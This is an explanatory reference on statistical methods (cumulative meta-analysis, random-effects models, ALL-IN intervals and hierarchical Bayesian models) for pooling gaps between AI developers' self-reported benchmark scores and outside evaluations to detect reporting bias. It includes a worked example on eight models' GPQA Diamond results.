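# Pooling evidence of reporting bias across successive AI model releases

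## What is reporting bias, and why does one release rarely show it?

AI developers test their own models and publish the results, usually at release, in a model report (some call it a system card). Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers as a percentage. Others look for dangerous capabilities, such as useful help with a biological weapon. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on the published results but can seldom check them against results from another source. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

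The results a developer reports may slightly favour its own models. A bias of a point or two is hard to see in any one release because chance alone moves a test score by more than that. Statisticians in other fields address this problem by pooling, which means combining many weak measurements into one estimate or test. Here the measurements would come from successive releases by one or more developers.

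### Results, gaps and bias

A self-reported result is a number that a developer publishes about its own model. An outside result is a measurement of the same model on the same test by a body the developer does not control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for independence. Evaluators must be free to choose methods and publish findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access, and they must be able to repeat the tests over time. Taking part in someone else's test does not meet that standard. A body that depends on the developer for access may share some of the developer's bias, and comparing their results would then understate that bias.

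A matched pair is a self-reported result and an outside result for the same model and test. The gap is the developer's number minus the outside number, though its sign will need adjusting for some tests later in this report. *How We Built This*, the methodology page of a project that assembles matched pairs, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model, on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Xiaomi reported 83.7% and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%, so the gap is +0.2 points.

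Reporting bias is a systematic tendency for a developer's published results to favour the developer, whether or not anyone intends it. In a single release, a gap between the developer's result and an outside evaluator's can be partly chance. The bias is the part that would remain, on average, if both repeated their measurements many times. Medical researchers use the term more narrowly. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* defines it as a distortion that comes from selectively disclosing or withholding information. The wider sense also includes a result that a developer discloses in full but measured generously.

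### Where a gap comes from

Some of any gap between scores is due to chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the same test can give a different score. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, without disclosing that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

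A gap can also come from a different test method. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its model o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had used a format with one right choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a slightly different question set and had both models pick out every correct answer, which is harder. In that version, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. The 15-point difference between the two o3 results could have arisen without any favouritism. Results also depend on the prompts and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts at a task. Readers can rarely rule such differences out. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 pairings that both a developer and a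 third party had reported, looking for the basic settings needed for a rerun. The third parties supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Selective publication can bias a report even when every number is an honest measurement, because the developer chooses which numbers to publish after seeing the results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models, at a time when the site let certain developers publish only their best score. Suppose the variants are all equally good. Each score is then the true skill plus a chance error, and the highest of several scores will, on average, have a positive error. When an outside body retests the chosen variant, the new error averages zero, so the gap between the developer's score and the outside score tends to be positive. If the developer instead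 leaves a bad test out of its report, there is no self-reported score to compare with the outside one, and so no gap to measure.

The remaining bias is in the measurement itself. A developer might spend longer tuning prompts for its own model than for others, or grade its own model's doubtful answers leniently. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

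Reporting bias here includes selective publication and generous measurement, which both tilt the published record, but not chance or neutral differences in method. Pooling reduces only the part of the average gap between developers' scores and outside scores that is due to chance. It can't establish intent, because a careless developer and a dishonest one can leave the same average gap. Even *The Benchmark Trap*, which treats Llama 4 as a clear warning, concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. The gap also doesn't reveal whether a developer trained a model on material very close to the test questions, which many people would call cheating. Such training raises the score for everyone who runs the test, including the outside body, so the gap doesn't change.

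### Which direction favours the developer

A developer gains from a high score on a mathematics test, but it would usually prefer a low score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a low score supports the claim that the model is safe to release. Reed and colleagues note that a score below that of human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A developer can also easily understate a model's ability without noticing, since a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers did not try very hard to draw it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. Catalog of Bias warns of a similar asymmetry in medicine, where researchers over-report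 benefits and under-report harms.

A positive gap must therefore always mean that the reported score favours the developer. The gap is the reported score minus the outside score on an ordinary benchmark, and the reverse on a dangerous-capability test. Suppose a developer overstates its model's mathematics score by 3 points and understates its weapons score by 3. The raw differences of +3 and −3 average zero, and pooling more differences like these only makes the estimate of zero more precise. With the signs aligned, the average is +3.

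The choice of sign depends on a guess about the developer's incentives. That guess is disputable for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can also use a frightening result to advertise how powerful its model is. If that motive dominates, the sign should be reversed. An analyst can limit the damage by fixing the sign for each test before looking at any results, and by pooling the dangerous-capability tests separately so that a wrong guess there cannot cancel a real bias in the other tests. An analyst who chose the signs after seeing the results could find a motive for every gap, and even pure noise would then have a positive average.

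### Signals other than the gap

The gap is the most direct signal, and it has a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Two other signals don't require a matched pair. Dangerous-capability results might cluster just below a risk threshold, the level at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Or every mistake a developer later corrects might have made the model look better than it was.

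Both of these are counts, and a count's standard error becomes small enough to be useful only over many releases. If nothing steers the results, those very close to a threshold should fall on either side about equally often. With 16 such results, the share below the line has a standard error of 12.5 points, so 12 out of 16 would be two standard errors away from half, but a single release contributes only one or two. The developer must also have stated the threshold as a number in advance, and Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they examined gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. A cluster just below the threshold can also have an innocent explanation, because a developer that holds back every model above the threshold will produce one even if its numbers are accurate.

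Corrections have a similar weakness. If mistakes were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that five out of five corrected mistakes were flattering would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But critics probably search harder for flattering mistakes than for unflattering ones, so an even split is an unreliable baseline. Only the gap has a usable standard error of its own for a single release.

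### One release in numbers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from all the questions it might have contained. A share *p* of right answers on *n* questions then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If the developer and the outside body each use their own set of 200 questions, the two errors are independent and their squares add, so the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0 points.

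A test for bias needs a limit on how often it finds a bias that doesn't exist. At a one-sided 5% level, where only gaps in the developer's favour count, the threshold for finding bias is 1.645 standard errors, or 6.6 points. The test's power is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size if that bias exists. The test would detect a true bias of exactly 6.6 points only half the time, because chance pushes the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power, the true bias must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 10 points in total.

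A 10-point bias is very large. A 2-point bias would produce a statistically significant gap in about 13% of releases, compared with 5% if there were no bias. It is therefore unsurprising that Epoch AI found no significant gap for any of the eight models it compared, given standard errors of about 2 to 3 points.

Applying the same threshold to every comparison, regardless of the standard error, does not help. Reuel and colleagues flag any two scores that differ by more than 5%, and they acknowledge that this ignores sampling noise. Scores differed by more than that in 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations. But on the 200-question test above, two unbiased scores would differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time.

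The standard error of 4.0 points may well be too low. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times the naive one, because models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which a second language model grades the answers, and found that the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% too small once the choice of grader and the wording of the prompt were counted as sources of error. Doubling the standard error doubles the smallest detectable bias, to 20 points in this example.

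### Using the same questions on both sides

The easiest improvement is for both sides to use the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in a score into question noise, which comes from which questions are in the test, and answer noise, which comes from which answer the model happens to produce. If both sides put the same questions to the same model in the same way, an unusually hard set lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the gap, so only the answer noise is left. Under Wang's model of question difficulty, which fits the benchmarks in that study well, each kind of noise makes up half of the variance. The answer noise in one run of the 200-question test is then 2.0 points, and the gap between two runs has a standard error of 2.8 instead of 4.0.

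Answer noise also shrinks if the testers put each question to the model several times and average. For the same example, the arithmetic gives:

| How the two sides test | Standard error of the gap | Smallest bias detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 4.0 points | 10 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 2.8 points | 7 points |
| Same questions, one answer for the developer, ten for the outside body | 2.1 points | 5 points |
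| Same questions, ten answers each | 0.9 points | 2 points |

The bottom row is achievable only if the developer publishes more than one run. With a single published run, the answer noise in that run remains, and the outside body cannot get much below 5 points however often it repeats the test. The table also assumes that the developer and the outside body use identical methods. If their methods differ, some question noise may remain, as it does in comparisons between two different models, because the same questions are not always equally hard for both. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models only from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

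Given these figures, even fairly blatant selective reporting is hard to detect. A developer that ran the 200 questions ten times and published the best run would raise its reported score by about 3 points on average. An outside body that ran the same questions once would fail to detect this about three times in four.

### Why pooling helps

Averaging the gaps from several releases reduces chance error, provided the errors are independent, but leaves the bias at full size because it is present in every gap. A shared offset, which is a difference in test method that moves all the gaps in the same direction, also remains at full size. If each of *R* gaps has a standard error of *s*, their variances add up to *R* × *s*², so the average has a standard error of *s*/√*R*. The standard error in the first example was 4.0 points, which falls to 2.0 with four releases and 1.0 with sixteen. The smallest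 detectable bias falls in proportion, from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.5.

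## How does cumulative meta-analysis combine releases?

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. A cumulative meta-analysis updates that estimate each time a new study appears. Here, each study is a release with a matched pair, and the result to combine is the gap.

The method comes from medicine. In *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) applied it to 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The trials ran from 1959 to 1988. By 1973, after eight trials and 2,432 patients, the pooled result showed a consistent, statistically significant reduction in deaths. The next 25 trials, with another 34,542 patients, did little except narrow the interval around the estimate. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* credits Lau and colleagues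 with introducing the concept, although *Flogging dead horses* dates its use to 1981. If AI developers had a small, steady reporting bias, the evidence for it might likewise be present in published results for years before anyone pooled them.

### Weighting the gaps

Averaging is simple when every gap has the same standard error. In practice some outside bodies ask more questions than others, and a gap measured on 1,000 questions is stronger evidence than the same gap measured on 100. The usual solution is to weight each gap by 1 divided by its squared standard error. For gaps *D*ᵢ with standard errors *s*ᵢ:

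pooled gap = Σ(*D*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

standard error of the pooled gap = 1 ÷ √Σ(1/*s*ᵢ²)

A gap with a standard error of 2 points gets four times the weight of one with a standard error of 4. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, that these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. If every standard error equals *s*, the second formula reduces to *s*/√*R* for *R* releases. To update the estimate, an analyst adds the new release to both sums and divides again.

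These weights favor benchmark scores near 0% and 100%, where the standard error is smallest. A model that scores 95% gets about five times the weight of one that scores 50% on the same number of questions. But a developer can't inflate a score of 95% by much, so the pooled estimate depends most on the releases with the least room for bias. An analyst could leave out tests that models have nearly saturated, or pool differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), which reverses the weighting. According to Deeks and colleagues, relative measures such as odds ratios also tend to be more consistent across medical studies than differences in percentage points.

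### Allowing the bias to vary

These formulas are the fixed-effect version of meta-analysis, which usually assumes that every gap estimates the same underlying bias. But the bias may differ between releases. A developer might overstate one model's score by 1 point and the next one's by 4, perhaps because a different team ran the tests. This real variation, beyond chance error, is called heterogeneity.

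A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true gaps follow a distribution, usually a normal one, with standard deviation τ (tau), and estimates the centre of that distribution. It weights each gap by 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²) instead of 1/*s*ᵢ², and the same change applies in the formula for the standard error.

Heterogeneity makes the weights more equal. With standard errors of 2 and 4 points, the fixed-effect weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1. If τ is 3 points, the ratio falls to about 1.9 to 1, because even a precise measurement of one release is only a rough guide to the others. Heterogeneity also keeps the standard error of the average from falling below τ/√*R*, however many questions the testers ask. With τ at 3 points and nine releases, that minimum is 1 point, and only adding releases can lower it.

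The analyst has to estimate τ from the gaps themselves, usually with the help of a statistic called Cochran's Q:

Q = Σ(*D*ᵢ − pooled gap)² ÷ *s*ᵢ²

where the division applies to each term before adding. If chance alone separates the gaps, Q will average *R* − 1, its degrees of freedom. The simplest method of estimating τ, by DerSimonian and Laird, attributes any excess over *R* − 1 to heterogeneity and sets τ to zero if there is no excess. Deeks and colleagues note that other estimators perform better, but that none does well with only a few studies. A test based on Q also has low power in that situation, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the bias is constant. They advise against ever using the test to choose between the two models.

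The choice between the two models is better based on the question being asked. The fixed-effect estimate describes the typical gap in the releases already measured, which is what a critic of past reports needs. A customer deciding how much to discount a developer's next score needs the random-effects average and the variation around it. For this purpose, Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect in a new, similar study. It is wider than the interval for the average because it includes τ.

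### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, published a table that suits this method. It lists self-reported and independently measured GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, each from a different developer. None of the gaps between the two scores was significant on its own, and Epoch AI did not pool them. The pooled figures here are this reference's own calculations from the table.

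The first two steps show how the calculation works. Mistral Large has a gap of −2.7 points and a standard error of 2.7, so its weight is 1/2.7² = 0.137. DeepSeek R1 has a gap of −0.2 and a standard error of 3.2, so its weight is 0.098. The pooled gap is (0.137 × −2.7 + 0.098 × −0.2)/0.235 = −1.7 points, with a standard error of 1/√0.235 = 2.1. Adding the other models in order of release gives:

| Model added | Release | Gap | Standard error | Running estimate | 95% interval |
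|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2407 | July 2024 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −8.0 to +2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −1.7 | −5.7 to +2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | +2.8 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −3.3 to +3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −2.7 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | +1.6 | 2.6 | +0.4 | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.5 |
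| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | +1.7 | 3.2 | +0.6 | −1.4 to +2.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | +1.2 | 2.2 | +0.7 | −1.1 to +2.5 |

Epoch AI's table has no dates, so the order follows the developers' public release dates. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's date is ambiguous, because Google offered an experimental version in March 2025 and made the model generally available in June. Using March instead of June would change the third and fourth running estimates to −0.4 and +0.4 and leave the later ones unchanged.

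After eight models, the pooled gap is +0.7 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it isn't significant either. Grok 4 and GPT-5, which have the smallest standard errors, account for 38% of the total weight.

The rise in the running estimate from −2.7 to +0.7 is weak evidence that developers became more generous to themselves. The first estimate came from a single noisy gap, and its interval contained every later estimate. To look for a change over time, an analyst would have to compare early gaps with late ones, and eight models are far too few for that.

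### What the interval excludes

Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation seems to be rare. Eight non-significant tests are weak support for this. If every developer overstated its score by 2 points, and the standard errors in the table are right, each test would have a 10% to 17% chance of a significant result, and all eight would be non-significant about 35% of the time. With no bias, all eight would be non-significant about 66% of the time, which is less than twice as often.

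The pooled 95% interval excludes an average bias above about 2.5 points. No single model's interval in the table does, and even the interval for Grok 4, the most precisely measured model, extends to +4.4. Pooling also reduces the smallest bias detectable with 80% power to 2.3 points, from between 5 and 8 points for the individual models.

The data are compatible with an average bias of 1 or 2 points, and also with no bias. The interval doesn't limit any one developer's bias to 2.5 points. Llama 4 Maverick's interval runs from −2.7 to +8.3, and a large bias at one company would shrink when averaged with seven accurate reports. The result is good evidence against widespread inflation of 3 points or more on this benchmark, but it provides little evidence about smaller biases.

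### Problems with the inputs

The standard errors may be too small, because Epoch AI calculated them for its own scores and treated the developers' scores as if they had no chance error. If the developers' errors were independent and equally large, the pooled standard error would rise to 1.3 points, and the interval would run from −1.9 to +3.2.

But the two sides probably used the same questions, since GPQA Diamond is a fixed set of 198. If so, most of the question noise included in Epoch AI's standard errors cancels out of the gap, which makes those errors too large for this purpose. Cochran's Q is about 2.5, while chance error of the stated size would produce 7 on average, so the gaps scatter only about 60% as widely as the standard errors imply. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a Q this low would occur about 7% of the time even if the standard errors were right.

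Because Q is below 7, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ is zero, and the random-effects result is the same as the fixed-effect one. But eight gaps are too few to rule out real variation. If τ were 2 points, the pooled gap would still be +0.7, but its interval would widen to between −1.6 and +3.0, and the prediction interval for another model would run from about −5 to +6.

A different adjustment, HKSJ, estimates the standard error from the scatter of the gaps instead of relying entirely on the stated errors. It gives a narrower interval, from −0.6 to +2.0. Deeks and colleagues warn that HKSJ intervals can be too narrow when the estimated heterogeneity is zero, as it is here.

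Mistral did not report a GPQA result for this model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. On a strict definition, that result isn't self-reported and should be excluded. Without it, the pooled gap rises to +1.1 points, with an interval from −0.8 to +3.0. The seven remaining gaps are very close together, and their HKSJ interval, +0.3 to +1.9, excludes zero.

This version doesn't justify accusing developers of bias, because it relies on an exclusion made after seeing the results and on an interval known to be too narrow in such cases. Even a real average gap of 1 point could come from a difference in test method. The verdict in this example depends heavily on one debatable data point and on the choice of standard error, so an analyst should settle both before looking at the gaps.

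Epoch AI also included only one model per developer, the best performer it had tested, so the table can't show whether any of the eight companies has a consistent pattern across models. This choice may also hide a little bias. If a developer has several models of similar ability, the one with the highest outside score will tend to have been lucky in the outside test, which makes the gap smaller. This effect is probably slight when the newest model is much better than its predecessors.

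### The cost of checking after every release

The intervals in the table are valid for an analyst who checks the results once. In a cumulative meta-analysis, people are tempted to check after every release and announce a finding as soon as one appears, but each check adds another chance of a false positive.

Five unrelated tests, each with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Successive looks at a running estimate share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly. It is about 14% for five equally spaced looks with equally precise gaps, and about 19% for ten. This chance keeps rising with more looks, and ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* that an ordinary 95% interval is certain to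 miss the true value eventually if the updates never stop.

Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017) argue in *Living Systematic Reviews* that someone who only wants the best current estimate can update an ordinary meta-analysis as often as they like, provided that readers know the estimate may change. Someone who will act on the result needs to correct for the repeated updates. A regulator who opens an inquiry when the average gap becomes significant would therefore need the correction, but a public tracker of average gaps would not.

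Correcting for repeated testing delays the point at which a result counts as significant. Simmonds and colleagues compared several methods on 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding peptic ulcers. The ordinary running estimate became significant after four trials. Two methods with a planned maximum amount of data crossed their thresholds at 10 and 11 trials, although one had touched its threshold earlier. Two methods without a planned maximum needed 16 or 17 trials.

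Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, reanalysed the streptokinase trials with a correction for both repeated testing and heterogeneity, and found that the evidence became conclusive in 1985 rather than 1973. They also argued that the trials should not have been pooled, because some compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with a different active drug, and because the trials measured deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. Their paper is a preprint, they had not registered a protocol, and they work at the unit that developed the correction. Still, their reanalysis suggests that the best-known success of cumulative meta-analysis depends on which trials are judged similar enough to pool and how often the analyst tests the data.

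### When earlier results decide what comes next

Repeated looks are a problem even if every release gets an outside test. But outside tests cost money and require access to the model, so evaluators choose which releases to check. If earlier gaps influence that choice, the pooled estimate can be wrong even on the first look.

ter Schure and Grünwald (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, call this accumulation bias. It occurs when the results so far affect whether anyone carries out another study, or whether anyone combines the studies at all. It differs from publication bias because nobody hides a result. Each new study is unbiased by itself, but a long series of studies is more likely to exist if its early results were striking.

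Their main example, the Gold Rush, assumes the treatment has no effect. A significant favourable result always leads to another study, and a significant unfavourable result ends the series. A non-significant result leads to another study 10% of the time after the first study and 2% of the time after later ones. An ordinary test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% then gives a false alarm in 10% of series with two studies, 23% with three, 40% with four and 53% with five. These rates come from deliberately extreme assumptions. The example also shows that subtracting the average distortion doesn't fully correct the test, because the selection changes the shape of the distribution as well as its centre.

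A milder version could easily occur with AI releases. For example, there might be no reporting bias and a standard error of 4 points on each gap, with an outside body retesting a developer's next model only if the first gap was above +4. About 16% of first gaps would exceed that threshold, averaging +6.1 points. The second gap would average zero, but the average of the two would be about +3 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would falsely indicate bias in about 23% of these pairs.

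The distortion can also be downward. Ter Schure and colleagues note that medical researchers often run a third trial because the first two disagree, and drop the question if those two agree. If evaluators did the same with AI developers, they would stop testing a developer once two gaps had clearly indicated bias. The longer series would then contain more of the contradictory results, and pooling them would understate the bias.

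The timing of the analysis can also bias it. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* that a review prompted by a striking trial may include an unrepresentative set of results. Pooling a developer's gaps just after a scandal about its latest model creates the same problem, because the last data point was chosen in response to the scandal.

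### Intervals for open-ended updating

*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) presents Anytime Live and Leading INterim meta-analysis, a method that deals with both repeated looks and accumulation bias. It is designed for a series in which the analyst doesn't know how many studies will arrive or when. The method uses e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it.

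In the simplest form of ALL-IN meta-analysis, the weighted average stays the same and only the interval changes. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. An ALL-IN interval extends about three, and more when there is little data. In return, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in the series contain the true value. Because this guarantee includes the last interval, it holds whatever rule decides when the series stops, even if the analyst doesn't know the rule. For example, it holds if evaluators continue the series because a gap is large or stop because it is small.

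ter Schure and colleagues illustrate this with seven trials of whether the BCG vaccine, developed against tuberculosis, protected healthcare workers from Covid-19. Five of the trials stopped recruiting early, possibly because the results looked disappointing. An ordinary interval takes no account of that possibility, but the ALL-IN interval remains valid either way. It ran from a 24% reduction in the rate of infection to a 27% increase.

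With a similar multiplier of about three, the interval for Epoch AI's eight models would widen from −1.1 to +2.5 to roughly −2.1 to +3.4. Narrowing it to the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many releases of similar precision. Usually fewer extra releases are needed, because an analyst who may stop at any time can stop early when the bias is large. The wider interval is unnecessary for Epoch AI's table as published if nobody chose the models or the date because of earlier gaps. ter Schure and colleagues make the same point about five trials of an mpox drug, which began independently of one another's results and were unlikely to have successors. A tracker that adds each new release indefinitely needs the wider interval.

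ALL-IN can't correct bias in the individual gaps. If an outside body publishes its measurement only when it embarrasses the developer, the gap is biased before it enters the average. Ter Schure and Grünwald acknowledge that heterogeneity is also a problem, because it takes many trials to estimate and overcome the variation between them. They suggest that researchers agree on common designs before the trials start. Outside evaluators of AI models could do this by naming the developers and benchmarks in advance, using one test method, and publishing the result for every major release, whether or not the gap is interesting.

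## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model combine releases and developers?

A meta-analysis combines all its gaps into one average, which describes the industry rather than a single developer. An average of one developer's gaps is less precise, with a large standard error, because few developers have more than a handful of releases with outside results. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates a separate bias for each developer and uses the other developers' gaps to make each estimate more precise. The Bayesian version expresses every estimate as a probability distribution.

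### Building the model

The model starts with a gap for each test. If an outside body retests release *i* from developer *j* on benchmark *k*, the gap *D*ᵢⱼₖ is the bias of that release, *b*ᵢⱼ, plus a chance error with standard error *s*ᵢⱼₖ:

*D*ᵢⱼₖ ~ Normal(*b*ᵢⱼ, *s*ᵢⱼₖ²)

The sign "~" means "follows the distribution", and the brackets hold the mean and the variance. The release biases vary around that developer's average, *m*ⱼ, with standard deviation τ:

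*b*ᵢⱼ ~ Normal(*m*ⱼ, τ²)

This is the τ of a random-effects meta-analysis, except that it now measures variation within one developer. The developers' averages vary in turn around an industry mean μ (mu), with standard deviation ω (omega):

*m*ⱼ ~ Normal(μ, ω²)

The analyst must also supply a prior for each of μ, τ and ω, which is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in. Normal(0, 2²) would be a reasonable prior for μ, since it puts 95% of the probability between about −4 and +4 points and favours neither sign. τ and ω are standard deviations and can't be negative, so a common prior for them is the positive half of a normal curve.

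Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of values by the probability of the observed gaps if those values were true. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, which describes how plausible each set of values is given the gaps. Models like this one rarely have a formula for the posterior, so software draws thousands of samples from it.

If the model and the prior are right, a posterior supports statements such as "there is a 73% probability that this developer's bias exceeds 2 points". A confidence interval doesn't support such statements, although many people read it that way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges this advantage of Bayesian methods, as well as their more principled inference in small samples, but the software it presents uses non-Bayesian intervals.

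The model treats developers as exchangeable. Before seeing any gaps, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger bias from one developer than from another, so swapping their names would not change the model. Exchangeable developers can still have very different biases. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) makes the same assumption about test questions and suggests dividing them into finer groups where they differ systematically. An analyst could similarly give developers that publish their models' weights a separate mean from those that don't, since they may have less room for bias when anyone can rerun their tests. But splitting six developers into two groups leaves very little data for estimating either mean. Releases may not be exchangeable either, for example after a change of test method, and some models give older releases less weight for that reason.

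### A developer with four releases

Suppose the industry mean is +0.5 points and developers vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. One developer has four releases with an average gap of +4, and each gap has a standard error of 3. For simplicity, assume this developer's bias is the same in every release (τ = 0).

The average of four gaps has a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5. The model weights each piece of information by 1 divided by its variance, as in a meta-analysis. The developer's average has a weight of 1/1.5² = 0.444, and the industry distribution has a weight of 1/2² = 0.25. The estimated bias is therefore

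(0.444 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.444 + 0.25) = +2.7 points

and its standard deviation is 1/√(0.444 + 0.25) = 1.2. The 95% interval runs from +0.4 to +5.1.

This is partial pooling. Without pooling, the estimate would be the developer's own average, +4. With complete pooling, every developer would get the industry mean, +0.5. Here the developer's own gaps have 64% of the weight. If the developer had 16 releases with the same average, its own gaps would have 88% of the weight, and the estimate would rise to +3.6.

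The estimate shrinks towards the industry mean because an average gap of +4 is more likely to come from a moderate bias plus a favourable chance error than from a very large bias. Only about 4% of developers in this example have a bias above 4 points. Real variation between releases makes the estimate shrink further. If τ were 2 points, the estimated bias would be +2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.3.

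Shrinkage reduces the typical error across all developers, but it can make the estimate for a particular developer worse. If this developer's true bias were +4, the estimate would average +2.7 over many repetitions. Shrinkage can also hurt companies that report accurately. If the industry mean were +3, a developer whose own gaps averaged zero would get an estimate of +1.1, mostly because of what its competitors had published. Such a company could fairly object that it isn't exchangeable with the others.

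The model also predicts the bias of a developer with no outside results. In this example, the prediction interval runs from −3.4 to +4.4 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

### The spread between developers

The estimate depends heavily on ω, the spread between developers. With a small spread, a large average gap looks like chance. With a large spread, the model mostly trusts the developer's own gaps. Halving or doubling the spread has the following effect:

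| Assumed spread | Weight on the developer's own gaps | Estimated bias | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Probability of a bias above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | +1.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 to +3.2 | 31% |
| 2 points | 64% | +2.7 | 1.2 | +0.4 to +5.1 | 73% |
| 4 points | 88% | +3.6 | 1.4 | +0.8 to +6.3 | 87% |
| No pooling | 100% | +4.0 | 1.5 | +1.1 to +6.9 | 91% |

The gaps provide little information about which row is right. Suppose there are six developers with four releases each, and every gap has a standard error of 3 points. If the true spread is 2 points, the six developer averages will typically scatter with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. An analyst who observed exactly that scatter would get a 95% confidence interval for the spread of 0.4 to 5.9 points. Over that range, the estimated bias of the developer in the example rises from +0.8 to +3.8.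 With five developers, the interval for the spread would run from 0 to 7 points.

About one time in eight, the six averages would vary less than chance error alone produces on average. A simple estimate of the spread would then be zero, and every developer's bias would be estimated as the industry mean. Testing each release on more questions helps only a little. Even if the analyst knew all six developers' biases exactly and their standard deviation was 2, the interval for the spread would still run from 1.2 to 4.9. Only adding developers can narrow it much, and few companies build the most capable models.

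A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible spreads instead of choosing one. If the analyst considered spreads of 1, 2 and 4 points equally likely beforehand, the estimated bias in the example would be +2.8 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The original calculation gave +2.7 ± 1.2, which leaves out the uncertainty about the spread. But when the data can't determine the spread, the result of the full analysis depends partly on the prior chosen for the spread.

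Such estimates can vary widely with the statistical method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divides the variation in benchmark results among several sources, including the question, the underlying model and the agent that runs the model. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the agent accounted for 4% of the variation in an ordinary mixed model and 47% in the Bayesian version. Part of the difference may come from using posterior means, which a few very large values can pull upwards. Estimating the spread between developers by two methods might well produce a similar disagreement.

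If the standard errors are too small, as naive ones often are, a hierarchical model will attribute the excess scatter to real differences between releases or developers. If it attributes the scatter to developers, it will shrink their estimates too little and make some developers look worse than they are.

### Bias models in medicine and polling

Medical statisticians have used models with this structure for years. In *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009) combined trials at low risk of bias with trials whose flawed conduct put them at high risk. In their model, the bias varies between trials in the same meta-analysis and between meta-analyses, and the overall mean bias is uncertain. Trials correspond to releases, meta-analyses to developers and the overall mean to the industry mean. Welton and colleagues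 could estimate these quantities from earlier meta-analyses, so the prior for a new meta-analysis came from data instead of opinion.

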